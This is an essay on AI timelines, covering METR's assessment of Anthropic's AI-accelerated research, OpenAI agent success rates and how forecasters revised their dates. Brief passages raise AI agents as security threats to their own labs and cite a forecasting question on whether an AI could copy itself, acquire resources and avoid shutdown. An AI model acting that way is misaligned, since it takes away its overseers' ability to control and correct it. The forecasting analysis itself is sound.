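Short timelines depend more on what AI does for the companies that build it than on what it does for paying customers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research says that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest advances in AI today. A company with a system as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it, and each generation of models could design the next.

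Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Suppose each generation of models doubles the speed of research, but the next generation needs 50% more research than the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 9, about 7 and about 5, and the total stays under four years no matter how many follow. If each generation instead needs two and a half times as much research as the last, the next three take 15, 19 and 23 months, even though AI speeds up the work by the same amount. In July 2026 METR published a note on a paper that models whether the feedback could sustain itself.

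The long-timeline camp has as much at stake, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement would count against their thesis.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez's podcast script for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had not reached this threshold, and that it invited METR to investigate the claim. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data. They had test scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, headcounts, records of agents' running costs, and about 15 interviews.

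METR published its assessment on 5 November. The scores of Anthropic's models on its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, illustrates the comparison with an invented index that used to rise 15 points a year and begins to rise 30. Based on its other evidence as well, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

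METR's estimate relies heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The company's own published estimates had been lower, at 1.5 or more in September and then 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher because it includes the newest models.

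METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez writes that almost every version still gave a figure of about two, though Thomas notes that the results spread more widely than the published interval. The speed-up is smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other developers rather than with Anthropic's own earlier models.

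METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving twice as fast as before, it would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, which fits Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 came from fairly small training runs. The speed-up also began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which suggests that AI is a cause. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding good leads only because staff could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

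But METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has been steady since then, those causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. Or the pace may still be rising, and a single straight line hides the increase. METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because some growth rates seem to have risen recently.

### Other explanations for the doubling

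Toby Ord, who had already questioned how long the industry's gains since 2024 could last, offered the most specific alternative. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time jump. Ord calculates that if Mythos was such a jump, progress on either side of it is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In Thomas's example, the index rises 28.5 points in a year at 1.9 times the old rate and 21 points at 1.4 times, so on Ord's reading Mythos would have added a one-time gain of about 7.5 points, or half a year of progress at the old rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

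Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Its pace doubled in late 2025, more than a year after OpenAI's had, so it may have adopted the same training methods later. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. Catching up explains the early part of the acceleration better than the recent part, because by spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had gone beyond what METR's task suite could measure. Rodriguez mentions that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced by it.

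The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to Naam's summary in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding contradicts METR's less than it seems to. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. Running thousands of copies of Claude on research also costs money, so Imas and Garicano may count as spending some of what METR counts as AI.

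If the speed-up comes from higher spending, Anthropic must keep raising its budget at the same pace to sustain it, whereas if it comes from better models, each model makes the next one cheaper to develop. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in the current one.

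### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let METR publish its conclusions about risk freely, but it also let Anthropic remove any information that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

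Naam finds this irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. He points to OpenAI, and lately Google, as companies that publish more. Zvi Mowshowitz is far more worried about AI than Naam is, but he also wanted fewer redactions, and in his newsletter thezvi he backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and METR's team still disagreed among themselves.

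The redactions weaken METR's 80% figure more than its 1.9. The public version includes the chart of index scores behind the 1.9, so Ord could propose another way to read it. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is missing, so outsiders can't reexamine it in the same way and should treat it as the opinion of a well-informed group.

METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic had said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers, so the statement was barely true. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the line set in its policy.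 Anthropic later said the same in a filing for its stock market listing, citing both its current pace and the models it expected next.

Outsiders may learn more from later assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement from October that has six METR employees working inside Anthropic with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them.

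### Whether this is ahead of *AI 2027*

Mowshowitz reads METR's result as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Rodriguez also says the scenario reaches this speed-up only in early 2027.

The two numbers measure different things, however. The multiplier in *AI 2027* counts progress on algorithms only, while METR's figure counts all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from computing power, whose growth has not sped up. For the total to double, the other half must have tripled:

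0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

In *AI 2027*, the multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, so by this calculation Anthropic was about three months early. But the multiplier covers only what AI contributes. If AI supplied 80% of the acceleration, the equation becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8, and Anthropic's multiplier is 2.6. If the scenario's multiplier grew steadily from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, it would have been about 2.5 in October, which would put Anthropic on the scenario's schedule.

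METR's estimate is so uncertain that it is compatible with almost any conclusion about the scenario. A total speed-up of 1.3 would mean a multiplier of at most 1.6, which the scenario reached in early 2026, while a total speed-up of 3 would mean a multiplier of up to 5. METR's central estimate still supports the scenario, because few people outside the short-timeline camp expected a speed-up that large by 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who takes fast takeoffs seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's report led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier.

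### What staff say about themselves

Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those using its most capable unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own research on how badly people estimate their gains. People other than *AI 2027*'s critics also doubt such figures. When Anthropic appeared to claim a fourfold gain from an earlier Mythos model, the LessWrong post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees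 4x more* endorsed a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times.

A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company can both be true. Demirer and colleagues' estimate implies that coding and human effort are poor substitutes for each other in software production. Under the formula it implies, if coding becomes 12 times as productive and the human steps stay the same, output rises by only 26%. To double output, the human steps must also become about 1.6 times as productive. The estimate comes from software releases and may not hold for AI research, but the staff of an AI company could easily notice the twelvefold gain in coding and overlook the smaller gain in the human steps.

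In a survey with a better question, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate still rests on opinions about a hypothetical choice, but it is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic and far below 12.

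### Agents at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its first detailed figures on 6 September, when it also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. For the figures, an AI agent reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

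In an update on 18 November, OpenAI reported that the success rate of agents working unaided had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but on only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories of work, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

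OpenAI warned that the rise may partly reflect changes in what researchers ask agents to do. If researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over more suitable tasks, the success rate will go up even if the model hasn't improved. But the success rate will understate any improvement if researchers come to trust the agents and give them harder tasks.

Researchers' use of agents grew much faster than the agents' success. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

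Model capabilities have grown much more slowly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's own estimate of 14 since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, compared with METR's 90% for Anthropic. Long-timeline readers can fairly ask what all those agent-hours achieved. But most of the growth in use came after May, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, so an average that starts in August 2025 isn't a good test of how much agents can speed up research. A model that began training after the surge would be a better test.

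Google DeepMind published a similar chart of task success when it announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. The chart covers a single period, so it shows the level of success but not how it changed over time.

### The trend and the level

Short-timeline readers of OpenAI's four success rates can point out that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, while long-timeline readers can point out that agents still fail more than half of those tasks.

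| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates from fitting METR's time-horizon curve to OpenAI's figures. The fit treats the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric means of each group's lower and upper bounds.

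By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents gained more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the fitted curve became flatter, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the table. Still, Naam also arrived at 16 minutes for OpenAI, using a fuller set of its data. The trend therefore depends on which horizon is used, and only the 50% horizon is growing at a speed that fits short-timeline forecasts.

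A success rate can't keep doubling either, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. The odds of success are better to extrapolate, and they rose from 0.30 to 0.85 on the two-to-four-hour tasks. If they kept multiplying at that rate, agents would succeed on 80% of these tasks by about August 2027 and on 95% by the middle of 2028. A trend can be used to estimate when agents will reach a given success rate, but two dates are very little to extrapolate from.

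The level of success, by contrast, indicates what a researcher can do with an agent now. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. The March agent, which succeeds 23% of the time, would save 26 minutes on average (0.23 × 180 − 15), and the October agent, which succeeds 46% of the time, would save 68. If describing and checking take an hour instead, the March agent would lose 19 minutes and the October agent would save 23. An agent that usually fails can therefore be worth using, and a modest improvement can determine whether it saves time. This may be why usage at OpenAI rose so much faster than the success rate.

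An agent with a 46% success rate would complete ten such tasks in a row, with nobody checking or retrying, about once in 2,400 attempts. At 80% it would succeed about one time in nine, and at 95% about three times in five. METR's finding at Anthropic concerns people who work with agents and correct them, whereas a runaway loop would need agents to work in a way closer to the unsupervised chain.

### Benchmarks against office work

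Naam argues that well-known forecasts mistake performance on benchmarks for performance at work. He estimates the newest models' horizons using a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, then compares the results with the companies' own data. His estimates are 41 times as long as Google's nine-minute horizon and 33 times as long as OpenAI's 16-minute one. By his account, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates by a factor of more than 100.

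Part of this gap was already known. METR times people who are new to the code, and in its small test they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If that holds at OpenAI, a gap of about two- to sevenfold remains unexplained. Vague requests probably explain some of the rest. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which sharply lowers the 80% horizon. Naam's figure for OpenAI already adjusts for some of this, and he says the size of the adjustment hardly affects his conclusions.

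His evidence for the gap itself is strong, since the companies had no reason to make their agents look worse than they are. In late 2026, an agent with a benchmark horizon of 30 hours could do far less than 30 hours of unsupervised research. The claim that the gap keeps growing is less secure, because it depends on the 80% horizon, where growth was slowest and the data thinnest. On the rough figures above, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubled every five months and METR's every 3.6, so the gap at 50% is also widening, but far more slowly.

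Naam's comparison and METR's can both be right because they measure different things. Naam measures how long a task an agent can do alone, while METR measures how quickly a company's models improve when people and agents work together. A research team could double its pace with agents that reliably do only 16-minute jobs if it gave them thousands of such jobs a day. Short-timeline readers have to assume that this help will lead to full automation, and Naam gives them a reason to expect full automation to take longer than the benchmarks imply.

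### Who has the ideas

Anthropic measures how much of its research its models do with an index that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 for any of the work. Extrapolating from these figures, Todd projects that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is like the work Claude already leads.

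Kapoor and Narayanan tested that assumption in two experiments, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In each, they gave frontier agents the main question of an unpublished AI paper, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to answer it. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed both results and rejected them. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped these based on poor or synthetic data. When an AI reviewer criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

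Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. But the questions were new and had no answer key, so the test avoids the problems of leaked answers and automatic scoring that affect most benchmarks.

OpenAI's data show a similar weakness and a small sign of change. In its September post, the company said high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. In the November report, its researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the day of the report, the pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, and another credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring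 still attributed every idea they named to people. One pre-training researcher said he knew better than the agents which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident this would last.

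## Who changed their forecast, and whose forecasts held up

Some forecasters moved their published dates towards the other camp's, either earlier or later, and gave their reasons, so not everyone treated every result as confirmation of their own view. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, whose team moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026.

### The *AI 2027* team's dates

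The team's dates refer to three milestones. An automated coder exists when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The team defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

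| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | "around 2030" | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before METR's November report | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

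Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing the scenario, according to his co-author Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander suggests reading the scenario as a fast case, quicker than about four-fifths of the futures the team thought possible.

Lifland moved his AGI date to 2033 in July 2025, because his team had corrected its forecasting model and METR's trial had found that AI slowed experienced developers. By November, he had moved it to 2035 based on early results from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because it predicted less of a speed-up in AI research before that point.

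Newspapers reported the delay as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030" alongside Gary Marcus's description of the scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles contained substantial errors. Still, Kokotajlo had pushed his median forecast back by about two years since the scenario appeared.

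The forecast dates moved earlier again in the spring. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons, mostly about METR's time horizons. METR's new task suite showed faster growth, and the latest models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This was a judgment that no measurement required, and at four months per doubling it alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

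In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their dates slightly and added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AGI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The wait is then

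5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives the spring of 2028. METR's second developer trial, which had found gains of 4% to 18%, served him only as a lower bound.

Two other methods, based on time horizons and on revenue, gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

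The same update clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government or company deliberately slowing it. The team conceded that it had been unclear about this before. A pause that delays a milestone will therefore not by itself make these forecasts wrong.

### A result that Kokotajlo thought very unlikely

METR's report on Anthropic appeared less than three months later. If Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) checked the probability their August model had given to a speed-up that large by November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, it was below 4%.

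The result surprised the short-timeline camp's best-known forecaster too. All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

They reached these dates partly by simulating many possible futures with their model and keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May made the date later, because it rules out futures in which growth was already faster. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

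Filtering has a weakness that the other methods share less. Suppose Kokotajlo had been 90% sure the model was sound, and thought that if it was unsound the speed-up had a 50% chance. Then

0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05,

so seeing the speed-up would cut his confidence in the model from 90% to about 42%. Filtering takes the few futures that match from a model that has just become doubtful. The team looked for the faulty assumption and reached no firm conclusion.

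One candidate is the change the team had made a year earlier, in December 2025, when it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR later reported that kind of speed-up. The change was reasonable at the time, since METR's own trial had just shown developers losing time with AI. If METR's later estimate is right, the change moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

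METR's estimate is uncertain, and the lower end of its range is less surprising. If Anthropic's total speed-up is only 1.3, AI's share is about 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. The team also published eight days before OpenAI's figures, which showed only a small acceleration. According to Mother Jones, those figures encouraged critics who take AI seriously but doubt a runaway loop.

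### Who else moved

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, changed his forecast in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it didn't happen. He now thought AI probably wouldn't be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028.

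He also saw a reason to raise his probability for 2033, because another year on METR's trend made the trend more trustworthy, though he thought the bad news outweighed it. A steady trend should move forecasts later for someone who had expected a sudden jump and earlier for someone who had expected a stall.

Redwood Research's later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports an update towards faster progress. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten its author's expectations. He gave this little weight on its own, since some models will be larger jumps than others, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again.

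Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, changed his forecast the most among the heads of AI companies whose dated statements are easy to compare. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or a little sooner, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. Progress in autonomous agents is part of the reason for the change.

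His April list of what AI still lacked included learning continually from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning, and he expects researchers to solve these first. He has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so his dates may not reflect only what he believes.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that short timelines spread quickly through the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models. By the end of that year, people's forecast dates were later than they had been before those models appeared. On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 in early 2026.

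Such swings can be reasonable, but can also be a sign of overreaction. Probability theory offers a rough test. If a forecaster correctly updates the probability, *p*, that something will happen by a fixed date, the squares of the changes in *p* should add up, on average over many questions, to the fall in *p*(1 − *p*). For a forecaster who goes from 50% to 25% and back, the squared changes are 0.0625 each and total 0.125, but *p*(1 − *p*) has not fallen, because it is 0.25 at both ends. One round trip proves little, since good evidence can arrive on both sides, but a forecaster who makes such trips habitually is reacting to noise.

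Some people with longer timelines shortened them as well. François Chollet halved his estimate after o3. Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that models couldn't learn on the job, partly revised his views after METR's report, and Mother Jones reported a similar change among some other sceptics. Paul Christiano, who had expected AI to improve smoothly and gave it only an 8% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025, now thinks progress could become very rapid within a year. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

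Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he had already made his own large updates and was surprised that so many people, including METR's team, had not expected the result. In a later post, he called many of the new forecast dates corrections of earlier failures to update. He has a point, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report.

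People who waited for METR can answer that Anthropic has an interest in how fast it appears to be moving, and that an outside check is more trustworthy than the company's own figure. Mowshowitz also warned against overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, so he moved less than the *AI 2027* team and has a later date.

### Who did not move

Some researchers at AI companies who had short timelines kept their forecasts through the slow months of 2025. AI Futures Project wrote in its April update that several researchers the team respects were insisting, in public and in private, that automation would arrive sooner than the team itself expected. The team gave this a little weight. If nobody at the companies had thought automated coding possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is slight evidence for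 it. But these researchers also have careers and shares that depend on the outcome.

Marcus is the clearest case on the long-timeline side of someone whose view did not change. He treated both GPT-5's launch and Apple's puzzle paper as confirmation of what he already thought. His description of *AI 2027* as science fiction includes no date that events could contradict, but some of his specific product forecasts have been right.

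Narayanan and Kapoor also kept their position, but they had said in advance that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change it. Ramez Naam went further and told the other side to change its position. He says some of the forecasters he criticises were "stunningly accurate" before anyone had data from real research work, but thinks data from OpenAI and Google should now take precedence over their charts.

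Williams, who calls himself a responsible sceptic, thinks sceptics like him must accept that the short-timeline camp could be right. He gives no date of his own.

### Scoring the forecasts

The most useful record comes from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, drew on its forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast capabilities would improve. For example, most forecasters expected METR's longest measured 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but a model passed that in April.

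Todd did better on that question. He forecast 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and was on track when he wrote. He scored five of his own forecasts, and three fell inside his stated ranges. The other two, on tests of mathematics and programming, predicted much slower progress than occurred. He attributes these misses to often forecasting about halfway between the faster trend of 2024 and the older one, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and it continued.

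Todd has a stake in this finding. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on risks from AI, and in March 2025 he published an article there arguing that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Many readers accused him of buying into company hype, and he can answer them by showing that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. He did report his own misses, and the panel's forecasts were on record before the outcomes. A more serious limit is that the questions overlap. One fast trend in AI training raised results in mathematics, programming and long tasks together, so missing all three was closer to one mistake than three.

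Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen months.

The *AI 2027* team has graded its scenario using measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. In spring 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70–90%. At the August pace, ten months of the scenario took between eleven and fourteen months in reality.

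Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the speed-up from AI had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One reply was that revenue, which is harder to inflate, has since overtaken the scenario's prediction. The other, from AI Futures Project, was that the scenario's starting estimate of the speed-up was too high. The team made that estimate in early 2025, before METR's trial appeared. AI's contribution in late 2025 was about what the team had assumed for the start of that year.

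By November, the team calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, it had gone from the scenario's worst result to one of its best. Part of that must be real acceleration, but part probably comes from a change in measurement. The early grades relied on estimates of how much AI helps staff, while the new grade relies on METR's reading of model scores.

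Events in the wider world fit the scenario less well. In the scenario, China's government combines the country's AI companies into one project by mid-2026, which had not happened. The leading company is also secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The team doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that standard, since neither is yet secure against its own AI agents. The scenario's largest error was on a survey measuring how much the public thinks about AI, which hardly changed.

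An older forecast supports Kokotajlo's reputation. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. Alexander, a friendly reviewer, lists errors such as placing AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 instead of 2022, starting American limits on chip exports about two years too late, and predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never arrived.

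Forecasts about the economy were much more accurate than forecasts about capabilities, since most people on the panel correctly expected no large effect on output or employment yet. Both camps expected this, so it doesn't favour either. The forecasters with the best record so far expected fast progress in the models and slow change outside the laboratories.

### Predicting, explaining and revising

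People often claim credit for results they didn't predict. Todd's forecast for the 80% time horizon was a prediction because it gave a number and a date and could have been wrong. After the Navier–Stokes proof, long-timeline readers said that mathematics suits reinforcement learning because proofs are checkable, but few had used that argument to forecast such a proof, so most were explaining the result after the fact. Lifland revised his forecast from about 2030 to 2027, conceding that the earlier date had been too late.

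*AI 2027* predicted a large speed-up from AI around the start of 2027, and the November result makes that prediction look good. But Kokotajlo no longer expected the speed-up when it came, because by August he was relying on a model that made it very unlikely. METR's report therefore supports the forecast he published in 2025 and counts against the one he held in 2026. He changed his number, and the team then began looking for an explanation.

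Revising a forecast takes more honesty than explaining it, but it does not make the forecast accurate. Lifland changed his dates each time in response to evidence. In 2025 he moved his AGI forecast from 2031 to 2035, and a year later he thought 2035 was much too late. He had also learned to add time for errors in his own models, which had worked well for the first model. In August 2026 he again added time, though less of it, and this time the surprise was in the opposite direction.

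### Asking in advance what would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Half were concerned experts, who gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other half were sceptics, mainly superforecasters, who gave a 0.12% chance. The participants discussed their reasons and looked for observations they could make by 2030 that would do most to bring their forecasts together. The study was about catastrophe rather than the date of AGI, but later AI results raise the same question of what evidence should bring opposing forecasts closer.

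One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the two groups' forecasts was whether a testing group such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would close, on average, about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. Neither group moved much towards the other during the discussions.

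The gap in odds helps explain why. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means about 1 to 832. To move a sceptic to the experts' view, a result would need a likelihood ratio of about 208. That is as strong as nearly eight independent results that are each twice as likely if the experts are right. Few results from 2024 to 2026 come close, and both sides would also have to agree on the ratio.

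Much of the two groups' disagreement was about how soon AI might do severe harm, and they agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned experts 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, which included extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery.
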